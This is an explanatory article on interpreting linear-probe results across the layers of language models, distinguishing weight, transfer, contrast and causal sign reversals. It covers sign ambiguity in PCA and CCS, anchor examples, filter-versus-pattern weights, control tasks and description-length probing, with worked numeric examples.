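# Checking probe results across network layers and interpreting reversals of direction

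## Layers, probes and four kinds of reversal

Language models such as GPT-2 and Llama pass text through a stack of layers, a dozen in the small ones and several dozen in larger ones. Researchers often use probes to find out where in the stack a property of the text becomes available, such as the tense of a verb or the truth of a statement. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts the property from the network's internal activations while the network stays frozen. Researchers fit one at each layer and compare the results. Sometimes an effect changes sign between layers, so that a measurement that counts towards one answer in the early layers counts towards the opposite answer in the late ones. Such a reversal may reflect how the network processes language, or it may come from the data, the extraction of the activations or the statistics. Researchers use the word "reversal"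 for sign changes in at least four different quantities, so the first step in telling these causes apart is to identify which quantity changed sign.

### The residual stream and depth

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each block of the network computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them:

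h(l + 1) = h(l) + block output

Here h(l) is a token's vector at layer l, and h(0) is the embedding, the vector that stands for the token before any block has run. The running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, split the block output into two parts: an attention part, which mostly carries information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Unrolled, their equations make the stream at layer l equal to the embedding plus everything that blocks 1 to l have added. (They leave out the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors along the way.)

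Neighbouring layers therefore differ by a single update. The vector has the same number of coordinates at every layer, so a researcher can apply a probe trained on layer 10 to the activations of layer 25. But a later block can cancel what an earlier one added by adding its opposite, and the equation does not require a coordinate to carry the same information at both layers.

A layer number means little unless you know how many layers the model has. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) lists 12 layers for GPT-2 Small, 28 for Qwen2.5 7B, 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and 48 for GPT-2 XL. Layer 11 is almost the top of GPT-2 Small, about a third of the way up Llama 3.1 8B and less than a quarter of the way up GPT-2 XL. Researchers therefore often give depth as a fraction, or speak of early, middle and late layers. These terms have no standard boundaries, but dividing the model into thirds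 is workable. In a 32-layer model, that makes layers 1–10 early, 11–21 middle and 22–32 late.

Even fractional depths do not match exactly between model families. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), adding a direction to the activations changed behaviour best at about 0.35 to 0.52 of the depth in two Llama models and Mistral, but at 0.63 to 0.70 in Qwen2.5. A "middle-layer" result from Llama may therefore correspond to one about two-thirds of the way through Qwen2.5.

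### Scores, mean differences and the AUC

A linear probe gives each activation a score:

score = w · h + b

The weight vector w, called the probe direction, has one coefficient for every coordinate of h. The dot product w · h multiplies w and h entry by entry and adds up the products, and b is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual way to train such a probe, converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels of the training examples as probable as possible. A positive score then means that "yes" is more likely than "no".

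A simpler way to get a direction, which requires no fitting, is to subtract the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. This mean difference can lie close to the direction of a trained probe. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares the two over 28 layers in a study of reasoning and memorisation. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) averages about 0.85 and never drops below 0.75. However, the task was easy, with both directions nearly perfect from the first layer on, and the agreement may well be weaker where the classes overlap more.

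Researchers commonly use the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge a set of scores. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), it measures how often a model's successful attempt at a problem outscores a failed attempt at the same problem.

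Take six sentences, three true and three false, and the scores of three imaginary probes for truth:

| Sentence | True? | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| Lima is in Peru | yes | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Oslo is in Norway | yes | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is in Peru | no | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lima is in Norway | no | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Oslo is in France | no | −3 | −1 | 3 |
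| **AUC** | | **1** | **0.5** | **0** |

Three true and three false sentences make nine pairs. Probe A scores the true sentence higher in all nine. Probe B gets four pairs right, four wrong and one tied. Counting the tie as half, that is 4.5 out of 9, an AUC of 0.5. Probe C gets all nine wrong, but its scores are A's with the sign changed, so unlike B's they separate the classes perfectly, and reversing the sign gives an AUC of 1. An AUC reliably below 0.5 is a sign that the scores contain information about the classes but rank them in reverse.

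The constant b shifts all scores equally, so it does not change their ranking. It does affect accuracy, because it helps determine whether a sentence's score is above or below zero.

### Layer curves and where they came from

To make a layer curve, a researcher collects labelled sentences, sets some aside for testing, runs them all through the frozen model and stores the residual-stream vector of a chosen token (often the last) at every layer. The researcher then trains a separate probe at each layer, scores it on the test sentences and plots the AUC or accuracy against depth. The curve shows how well the classes separate at each depth, but not the sign of the direction that separates them. Each probe learns its own orientation from the labels, so the curve can stay flat at 0.95 while the direction reverses.

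Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the general idea of probing back to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used probes to compare layers at different depths in image classifiers. They likened the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, which recognises objects in photographs, the probe's error on held-out images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block, with one tiny rise on the way. No layer can contain more information about the image than the layer before it, so Alain and Bengio attributed the improvement to later layers rearranging the information into a form that a linear classifier can pick up.

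In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) claimed that BERT, an early transformer from Google, resolves linguistic tasks in the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline: parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). They gave each classifier access to one layer and all the layers below it, rather than to a single layer, and measured how much the score improved when they added one more. The tasks were resolved at about the same relative depths in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT.

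The order held only on average. In a sentence about baseball, the classifiers first labelled "toronto" as a place, then switched to an organisation, the team, once the word's role in the sentence was clear. A reply, *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), reports roughly the same pipeline in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but with information more spread out across layers than the peak of a curve suggests.

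Li and Subramani revisited the question using 25 models, the largest of them Llama 3.1 8B, and six languages. They trained probes to predict a word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as *walk* for *walked*) and its inflection (past tense, plural and so on). Linear probes recovered the lemma with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but accuracy kept falling in later layers. In DeBERTa V3 Large, it fell from 0.9 to 0.3. Accuracy for inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 across all layers.

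The lemma curve is less reliable than the inflection curve. When Li and Subramani gave words random labels as a control, the probes did about as well as on real lemmas, so the lemma results may owe a good deal to memorisation by the probe. For inflection, the probes did much better on the real labels than on the random ones. Li and Subramani also conclude that word identity is encoded increasingly non-linearly with depth, but this remains unsettled because they describe the non-linear probe as better than the linear one at lemmas in one place and worse in another.

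### Four things that can change sign

| Kind | Probe or direction | Layers | Data sets | What changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight reversal | a separate probe at each layer | two | one | a named coefficient |
| Transfer reversal | one probe | two | one | the order of the classes |
| Contrast reversal | one probe | one | two | the order of the classes |
| Causal reversal | one direction, added as the model runs | two | one | the effect on behaviour |

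Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) report a weight reversal in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, a preprint on Greek word order. They compared clauses that put the subject first with clauses that put the verb first. They reduced each sentence's activations to four statistics (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis) and trained a logistic regression on these at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. Around layer 22 of 32, the dominant sign of the coefficients flipped, so statistics that had pointed to verb-first order now pointed to subject-first order. But the probes' AUC was declining towards chance in the late layers, and the coefficients of a probe that hardly separates the classes are weak evidence about the network's representations.

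The same experiment yielded a transfer reversal. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 together had an AUC below 0.5 when Zacharopoulos and colleagues applied it to early layers. They put much weight on the fact that the probe classified 99.3% of verb-first sentences as subject-first, but it also classified 98% of subject-first sentences that way. A probe that gives nearly every sentence the same label has a misplaced threshold, whatever else may be wrong with it. Of these figures, only the AUC measures how the probe ranks the two sentence types relative to each other.

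In a contrast reversal, the probe's direction flips between sets of sentences at the same layer. *Represented but misread* (2026), also a preprint, reports a probe that learned to separate true from false simple statements at two thirds of the depth and was then tested on negated statements about geography, such as "Paris is not in Peru". In two models without instruction training, OLMo 2 and Apertus, it generally scored the false statements as truer than the true ones. The separation between the classes was −1.28 and −1.43 standard deviations, which would correspond to AUCs of about 0.18 and 0.16 if the scores were normally distributed with equal spread. The probe had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, and the "not" made little difference to its scores. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), a probe made in the same way ordered the statements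 correctly in both models.

In a causal reversal, the same direction has opposite effects on the model's behaviour at different layers. For example, adding a "formality" direction might make a model's replies stiffer at layer 8 but more casual at layer 24. The closest result in the recent literature comes from a model of gene activity. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that steering with features at layer 0 pushed the predicted state of cells away from maturity, while steering with features at layer 17 pushed it towards maturity. These were different features, however, so the result does not show one direction changing its effect.

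A probe's sign also does not establish the sign of a causal effect. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions in attention heads (the parallel units inside the attention part of a block) that reliably score higher when a concept is present but suppress the concept when added. These directions appeared in three models, for concepts including corrigibility and short-sightedness.

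Reports often do not state which kind of reversal they found, and some use the word for something outside these four kinds. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), for example, describes a "polarity reversal" in which switching off a few attention heads in the middle layers made GPT-2 less sensitive to negation in the paper's artificial test sentences but slightly more sensitive to it in natural text. The sign of the ablation's effect differs between data sets, not between layers, and no probe was involved.

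### Readable, same format, used

Researchers offer layer-wise results in support of three claims, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

The most modest claim is that the property is readable at a layer, meaning that a simple classifier can recover it from the activations there. Good scores on held-out sentences support this claim, but poor scores do not refute it, since, as Tenney and colleagues warned, a pattern may be present in a form that their classifier misses. Contrast reversals also bear on this claim, because they cast doubt on which property the probe reads. In the negation example, the probe meant to detect truth did read a property from the activations, but that property was whether the city matched the country.

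A claim about format concerns whether the property keeps the same direction from one layer to another. A layer curve cannot show this, for the reason given above, so researchers compare coefficients or carry a probe across layers. Weight reversals and transfer reversals are evidence that the format changes, though the quality of that evidence varies. They do not show whether the network uses the property in either format.

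The last question, whether the model uses what the probe finds, is the hardest. Belinkov points out that the probe and the model are trained separately, so the probe's success links the activations to the property but not to the model's predictions. What the probe finds may be left over from earlier processing, as Barez and colleagues put it, and no later block may draw on it. Evidence of use has to come from changing the activations and measuring the effect on the model's output. Li and Subramani pushed activations along inflection directions and found a large effect at most depths, but they measured it in the predictions of their own probes. They did not test whether the models would have written a different word form.

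## What a change of sign can mean mathematically

When a researcher trains a new probe at each layer, the labels determine the sign of its direction. Swapping "yes" and "no" in the training data would change logistic regression's solution from w and b to −w and −b. So at any layer where the activations contain signal that the probe can use, its AUC on held-out sentences of the same kind is above 0.5. If a retrained probe scores clearly below 0.5, the likely causes are a mistake in the labels or a difference between the training and test sentences.

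A reversal can therefore be defined only relative to something that stays fixed. For a weight reversal, the fixed reference is a coordinate, whose coefficient the researcher reads at both layers. For a contrast reversal, it is the data set used to orient the probe, and for a transfer reversal, it is the direction from another layer. For a causal reversal, it is a measure of the model's output, such as how formal a reply is. If nothing fixed the sign at either layer, a difference in sign between them has no meaning, and some common methods leave the sign undetermined.

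### Methods that leave the sign open

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, without using labels. If v is that direction, −v is equally valid, because the activations vary equally along both. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, describe how this affects the singular value decomposition, which software usually uses to compute PCA. The sign is a by-product of the numerical routine. Two standard MATLAB functions gave opposite signs for three singular vectors of the same small matrix. In a table of alcohol consumption, life expectancy and heart disease, where every number is positive, the leading vector came out entirely negative. When Bro and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 face photographs from a set of 265, the second component sometimes came out with light and dark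 reversed.

In a plot of the leading component at each layer, true sentences may appear on the right at layer 10 and on the left at layer 11 only because the routine happened to return v for layer 10 and −v for layer 11.

Some software makes the sign reproducible by requiring the vector's largest entry (in absolute value) to be positive. The Python library scikit-learn has such a rule, according to *Truncated SVD*, a help page for a function in the language R. But the rule can create a reversal. For example, if the leading component is (0.72, −0.69) at one layer and turns very slightly, to (0.69, −0.72), at the next, the largest entry is now negative. The rule then flips the second vector to (−0.69, 0.72), and two nearly identical directions look like opposites. Bro and colleagues propose instead to choose each vector's sign to match the direction of most of the data. They warn that this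 choice becomes arbitrary when the data are split equally between the two directions. This may happen after centring, which is normally the first step in PCA.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a truth direction without labels, has a similar ambiguity. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, append "Yes" and "No" in turn to each question and record the activations for both versions. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from one group and the average "No" activation from the other, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. Then they train a linear probe whose output p, between 0 and 1, should be the probability that the text is true. The loss for one question is

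loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small only if one of them is close to zero, which rules out the trivial solution of outputting 0.5 every time.

A linear probe can replace every p with 1 − p by changing the signs of its weights and constant. Outputs of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" then become 0.1 and 0.9. The answer changes, but the loss is 0.01 both times. The two losses are exactly equal only if the outputs add up to one. For outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.05 before the swap and 0.02 after it, because the second term favours low outputs. This preference is unrelated to truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) remove it by changing the second term to favour outputs near one as well as outputs near zero. They prove that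 the corrected loss stays exactly the same when every p is replaced by 1 − p.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their loss does not specify which side means "Yes". They sketch a way to settle this without labels, using statements joined by "and", but in their evaluations they score both readings on the test set and report the better one. The reported accuracy therefore cannot fall below 50%, and a CCS layer curve made this way cannot show a reversal. The raw outputs can show one, but it need not mean anything, because training may have given the probes at neighbouring layers opposite signs by chance.

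The ambiguity matters most when the two signs suggest very different conclusions about a model. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, fitted CCS probes at every layer of 16 models, using pairs of harmful and harmless statements. They distinguish a "safe-aligned" pattern, in which the probe's outputs amount to accepting the harmless statement and rejecting the harmful one, from the opposite, "harm-aligned" pattern. For example, a probe might output 0.9 and 0.1 for the harmless statement with "Yes" and "No", and 0.1 and 0.9 for the harmful one. Changing the probe's sign turns this clear safe-aligned pattern into a clear harm-aligned one, but doesn't change the CCS loss or the two consistency measures the paper introduces. The sign must therefore be established by other evidence before anyone concludes from such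 a probe that a model believes harmful statements at layer 20. A pattern in which the probe accepts both a statement and its negation is safer to interpret, because with the other sign it rejects both, which is just as inconsistent.

### Fixing the sign with anchor examples

A few labelled examples are enough to settle the sign. The researcher sets aside a balanced group of them as anchors, keeps them out of the test set and uses the same ones at every layer. The procedure at each layer is then:

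1. Score the anchors with the direction and calculate their AUC.
2. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, keep the direction. If it is clearly below, multiply the weights and the constant by −1.
3. If it is near 0.5, record the sign as undetermined.
4. Evaluate the direction on the test set without changing the sign again.

Suppose the CCS directions at layers 9, 10 and 11 separate ten true anchors from ten false ones with AUCs of 0.04, 0.97 and 0.55. The researcher flips the direction at layer 9 and keeps the one at layer 10. The researcher assigns no sign at layer 11, because with ten examples in each class the AUC of a useless direction has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so 0.55 is well within the range expected by chance.

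An anchor AUC near 0.5 may also mean that the method found some other property. Farquhar and colleagues prove that CCS can reach its lowest possible loss with any yes-or-no feature of the questions, even one unrelated to truth, though the proof does not guarantee that a linear probe can express the feature. They tested this on film reviews by adding "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. At layer 30 of the 80-layer model Chinchilla, accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews dropped to chance, and in many of the CCS runs the probe instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. The runs differed only in the probe's random starting values, so in such an experiment the probe at one layer could track the sentiment while the probe at the next layer tracks the added word, and no choice of sign would make the two comparable.

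Anchors set a direction's sign according to whatever distinguishes the true anchors from the false ones. If all the true anchors are also shorter, a direction for length will pass the test. After anchoring, labels determine the orientation of a CCS or PCA direction at every layer, as they do for a supervised probe. Comparing the directions of two layers then makes sense, but interpreting their individual coefficients does not yet.

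### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists had to interpret classifier coefficients before language-model researchers did. They train linear classifiers on brain recordings and look at the weight of each measurement channel, such as an electrode. *A Sparse Representation-Based Algorithm for Pattern Localization in Brain Imaging Data Analysis* (2012) gives the older interpretation, in which a positive weight means the channel is more active during the task labelled +1 and a negative weight means it is less active.

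This is wrong in general, as *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows with a simple case. Channel 1 records the signal of interest plus noise, say the heartbeat. Channel 2 records only the noise. The best classifier subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, so its weights are +1 and −1, although channel 2 contains no signal. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* has a variant in which channel 1 records the signal *minus* the noise. The classifier then has to add the noise back, so both weights are +1. The weight on channel 2 changes sign between the two cases, even though that channel is pure noise in both.

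Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter from a pattern. The filter is the weights that extract the signal, and each weight reflects both the signal and the noise that the classifier has to cancel. The pattern is the strength and sign with which the signal appears in each channel. A probe direction is a filter, whereas a statement such as "this coordinate is higher for true sentences" describes the pattern.

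The formula for the best linear classifier shows how the two come apart. When both classes have normally distributed activations with the same covariance, its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the mean difference, and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies among examples of the same class and how the coordinates vary together. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in their preprint *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that, under these conditions, a logistic-regression probe with enough data has the same direction.

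Take activations with only two coordinates, a mean difference of (1, 0.5) and variances of 1. Positive examples are higher on both coordinates. If the correlation between the coordinates within each class is r, inverting the two-by-two matrix gives

w ∝ (1 − 0.5r, 0.5 − r)

The weights are proportional to (0.6, −0.3) at a layer where r is 0.8, and to (0.9, 0.3) at a layer where r is 0.2. The weight on coordinate 2 changes sign even though the difference between the classes is the same.

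The negative weight is correct. With a correlation of 0.8, an example that is one unit higher on coordinate 1 by chance is on average 0.8 higher on coordinate 2. Belonging to the positive class raises coordinate 2 by only 0.5 for each unit it raises coordinate 1. So if a positive and a negative example have the same value on coordinate 1, the positive one is on average 0.3 *lower* on coordinate 2, and the classifier uses this difference. With a correlation of 0.2, the positive one is on average 0.3 higher. The weight changes sign when the correlation equals 0.5, the ratio of the two class differences.

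| | Layer with correlation 0.8 | Layer with correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Probe weights, up to scale | (0.6, −0.3) | (0.9, 0.3) |
| AUC of the layer's own probe | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| AUC of the other layer's probe | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The layer curve barely changes, and each probe still ranks the classes correctly at the other layer. The probe weights reverse between the two layers without any reversal in transfer or in the class difference.

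Haufe and colleagues convert weights back to a pattern by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the data. For a single probe, this gives, up to scale, the covariance of each coordinate with the probe's score. In the example, multiplying by the within-class covariance gives (0.36, 0.18) at one layer and (0.96, 0.48) at the other, both proportional to (1, 0.5). Haufe and colleagues use the covariance of all the data, which also includes the difference between the classes, but Sadeghi and Becker show that the result is still a multiple of the mean difference. A researcher who has the labels can calculate the mean difference directly. If a coordinate's mean difference keeps its sign while its weight flips, the flip comes from the covariance. Weights and patterns are proportional only when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is not guaranteed in a residual stream.

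The sign of a coefficient can also depend on how strongly the researcher penalises large weights. Sadeghi and Becker's directions have the form (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, where I is the identity matrix and a larger λ brings the direction closer to that of the mean difference. In the example with correlation 0.8, the weight on coordinate 2 is negative for λ below 0.6 and positive above it. Many programs select the penalty separately at each layer, which can flip a coefficient's sign between two layers even if their activations are identical.

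These effects are unlikely to be small in practice. In Sadeghi and Becker's three models, the best-separating directions for truthfulness and sentiment had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.89. The cosine similarity between the probe and the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46, far below the average of about 0.85 in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, so close agreement between the two in one study does not guarantee it in another. The coefficients that flipped in the Greek word-order study were also filter weights. They weighted four statistics of the same activations, and those statistics may well be correlated.

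A pattern's sign still depends on which class is coded as positive. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* avoids this issue by converting weights into patterns and keeping only their absolute values. Absolute values would hide a reversal, so a study of reversals is better off coding the classes the same way at every layer and keeping the sign.

### Offset and inversion

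A probe from one layer can fail at another without any reversal. Take probe A from the earlier table of six sentences, and suppose that at a later layer every score is 5 higher:

| | True sentences | False sentences | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3, 2, 1 | −1, −2, −3 | 100% | 1 |
| All scores raised by 5 | 8, 7, 6 | 4, 3, 2 | 50% | 1 |
| All scores multiplied by −1 | −3, −2, −1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0% | 0 |

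After the shift, the probe labels all six sentences true, which is correct for three of them, but it still ranks them in the same order. Such an offset arises easily in the residual stream, because if the average activation moves by a vector m between two layers, every score moves by w · m, even if m has nothing to do with the property. Subtracting each layer's mean activation, calculated on the same balanced set of sentences, removes this offset.

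An accuracy of 50% can therefore mean that the signal is gone or that the threshold is in the wrong place. The AUC distinguishes the two. Accuracy far below 50% is better evidence of an inversion, but only if the classes are balanced. With 20 true and 80 false sentences, a large positive offset makes the probe classify every sentence as true, so its accuracy is 20% even if it ranks the sentences perfectly. Reporting accuracy separately for each class helps, because an offset makes the probe right on nearly all of one class and wrong on nearly all of the other.

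### When a fixed direction reverses

An offset moves both classes equally. For a fixed direction to reverse, the network has to move them by different amounts. Let D(l) be the difference between the average scores of the positive and negative examples along a direction w at layer l:

D(l) = w · Δμ(l)

Each block adds its output to the stream, so the class difference in its output adds to the class difference already there:

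D(l + 1) = D(l) + w · (class difference in the block's output)

The sign changes if the added term is opposite in sign to D(l) and larger in absolute value. If it is opposite but smaller, the separation along w shrinks without reversing. If it is equal, the means coincide. (In GPT-2 and Llama the blocks normalise only the copy of the stream that they read, so this sum is exact. BERT normalises the stream itself after each addition, and the rescaling can change D too.)

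Suppose the positive examples score 2.0 higher on average before a block. The attention part reduces the difference by 0.5, and the multi-layer perceptron (feed-forward layer) reduces it by another 2.3. The AUCs in the table assume normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 in each class.

| | Added to the difference | Difference D | AUC along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the block | | +2.0 | 0.92 |
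| After attention | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0.86 |
| After the feed-forward layer | −2.3 | −0.8 | 0.29 |

The direction w now ranks the classes in the wrong order. A new probe trained after the block could use w with the opposite sign, so its AUC would be at least 0.71 and its layer curve would show at most a dip.

A researcher can use this sum to decide where to look for the reversal. Attention contributed little, and the feed-forward layer contributed more than enough to reverse the sign. The reversal might still disappear if someone switched the attention off, because the feed-forward layer takes the result of the attention step as its input and might then have added something else. The change can also be spread over several blocks. If ten blocks each subtract 0.28, D also goes from +2.0 to −0.8, and the block in which it crosses zero is no more important than the other nine.

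The condition concerns averages, which a few extreme examples can move without changing the ranking much. If four positive examples score 1, 1, 1 and −9 and four negative examples all score 0, the mean difference D is −1.5 but the AUC is 0.75. A claim of reversal should therefore rest on both D and the AUC.

Even when both reverse, the reversal is only along w. Suppose the mean difference is (2, 0) at one layer and (−0.8, 3) at the next. The classes have changed places along coordinate 1, but they are now further apart, mostly along coordinate 2. "The network moved the distinction to another direction" describes this better than "the network inverted it". In a complete inversion, the new mean difference would point opposite, or nearly opposite, to the old one.

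A probe with noise-cancelling weights can reverse even when no coordinate does. Take the probe (0.6, −0.3) from the correlation example, where the mean difference was (1, 0.5) and D was 0.6 − 0.15 = +0.45. Suppose the next block raises the class difference on coordinate 2 from 0.5 to 3 and leaves coordinate 1 alone. Positive examples are still higher on both coordinates, but D is now 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, because the probe subtracts coordinate 2 to cancel noise and now subtracts a large part of the signal with it. Using the old mean difference as the fixed direction instead gives 1.25 before the block and 2.5 after it. A researcher can therefore detect this case by applying both directions at the later layer, since only the probe reverses.

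## Comparing layers against baselines

The calculations in the last section assume that each probe reads the property in its labels, but a high score on held-out sentences does not establish this. The probe may have learned the task on its own from thousands of labelled examples, using the activations only to recognise each word. The data set may also contain a giveaway, such as a word or a sentence length that tends to occur with one of the labels. Either problem can affect some layers more than others. If the probe at layer 3 relies on such words and the probe at layer 25 relies on the meaning of the sentence, their coefficients may well have opposite signs even if the network has not inverted anything. Researchers therefore compare layer curves with baselines, which are scores that a probe or a simpler classifier reaches for one of these reasons alone.

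### Information and access

Suppose a layer curve rises from 0.6 at layer 1 to 0.95 at layer 15. It is tempting to conclude that the later layer contains information that the earlier one lacked. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to this reading. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

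I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before anyone looks at the activations R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between them is the information R contains about the label. By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on R can increase this information, so layer 15 cannot contain more of it than layer 1. The same reasoning applies to Alain and Bengio's image classifiers. For BERT, Pimentel and colleagues prove that a sentence and its full set of output vectors contain the same amount of information about the label, as long as no two sentences produce the same vectors.

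A rising curve therefore shows that the information has become easier to extract. However, the theorem covers the vectors of all the tokens together, and researchers often probe only one token's vector. At layer 0, the vector for "love" in "greed can blind love" identifies the word and perhaps its position. Attention then brings in information from other words, so a single token's vector can gain information about the sentence in later layers.

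Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a weaker one underestimates it. This proved hard even in their own experiment, which compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, on parts of speech in eleven languages. Context cannot reduce the information, yet their estimate for BERT was higher than for fastText in only five languages. In Turkish, it was 0.13 bits lower. Such a shortfall has to come from training the probes on limited data, so even these scores partly reflect how easily a probe can extract the information. They call for a rigorous measure of this ease but do not offer one.

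### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising words. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 that has two recurrent layers on top of its word embeddings instead of transformer blocks. The real task was to label each word in English text with one of 45 parts of speech. They built the control task as follows:

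1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context.

"Love" might become an adverb everywhere. The rules of English don't help to predict such a tag, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and subtracted:

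selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their linear probe results in per cent. The untrained network has random recurrent layers on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings.

| | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

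Layer 1 is ahead by 0.6 points on accuracy, but layer 2 is ahead by 5.4 points on selectivity, so which layer is better depends on the measure. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify words more easily at layer 1, which is closer to the embeddings. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that identifies the word can usually predict its tag. Layer 1's lead in accuracy may therefore come from word recognition rather than a better representation of grammar.

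Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2 as more selective for all their probes, but their simplest probe was less selective on layer 2 (6.2) than on layer 1 (6.7) when the task was to find the word on which another word depends grammatically.

Selectivity also depends heavily on the probe. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on the real tags at layer 1, about the same as the linear probe, but it also reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. A layer comparison should therefore use the same type of probe with the same settings at every layer.

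Pimentel and colleagues question whether a good probe should be bad at memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raise a more serious objection for layer comparisons in *Probing via Prompting*. Accuracy on the control task depends on the network as well as the probe, although the task is supposed to measure only the probe's capacity. They trained a linear probe on random tags in GPT-2 Small and got an accuracy of 48.8%. After they reset the network's weights to random values, the accuracy was 35.8%.

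The control score also depends on the layer, so selectivity reflects both how easily a probe can read the part of speech and how easily it can recognise the word. Between layers 1 and 2 of ELMo, accuracy on the control task's random tags fell by 6.0 points while accuracy on the real tags fell by 0.6, so the whole gain in selectivity came from the drop in control accuracy. Readers can see this if a report gives both accuracies at every layer, but not if it gives only selectivity.

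### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of access more directly. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make the message shorter.

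The receiver also needs the probe. In the version that Voita and Titov call the online code, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without any probe, and both sides train the same probe on it. They use this probe to encode the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. The total cost is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block and the sum covers all later examples. Each p comes from a probe that has seen only the earlier blocks.

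This invented example has 800 sentences and two possible labels. For simplicity, the probe gives the correct label the same probability throughout a block.

| Sentences | Probability at layer A | Bits at layer A | Probability at layer B | Bits at layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 (no probe) | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.9 | 15 | 0.6 | 74 |
| 201–400 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.8 | 64 |
| 401–800 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.95 | 30 |
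| **Total** | | **160** | | **268** |

The probes reach the same final accuracy, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the layers. But the probe at layer B needs twice as many examples to reach it, which makes its code longer.

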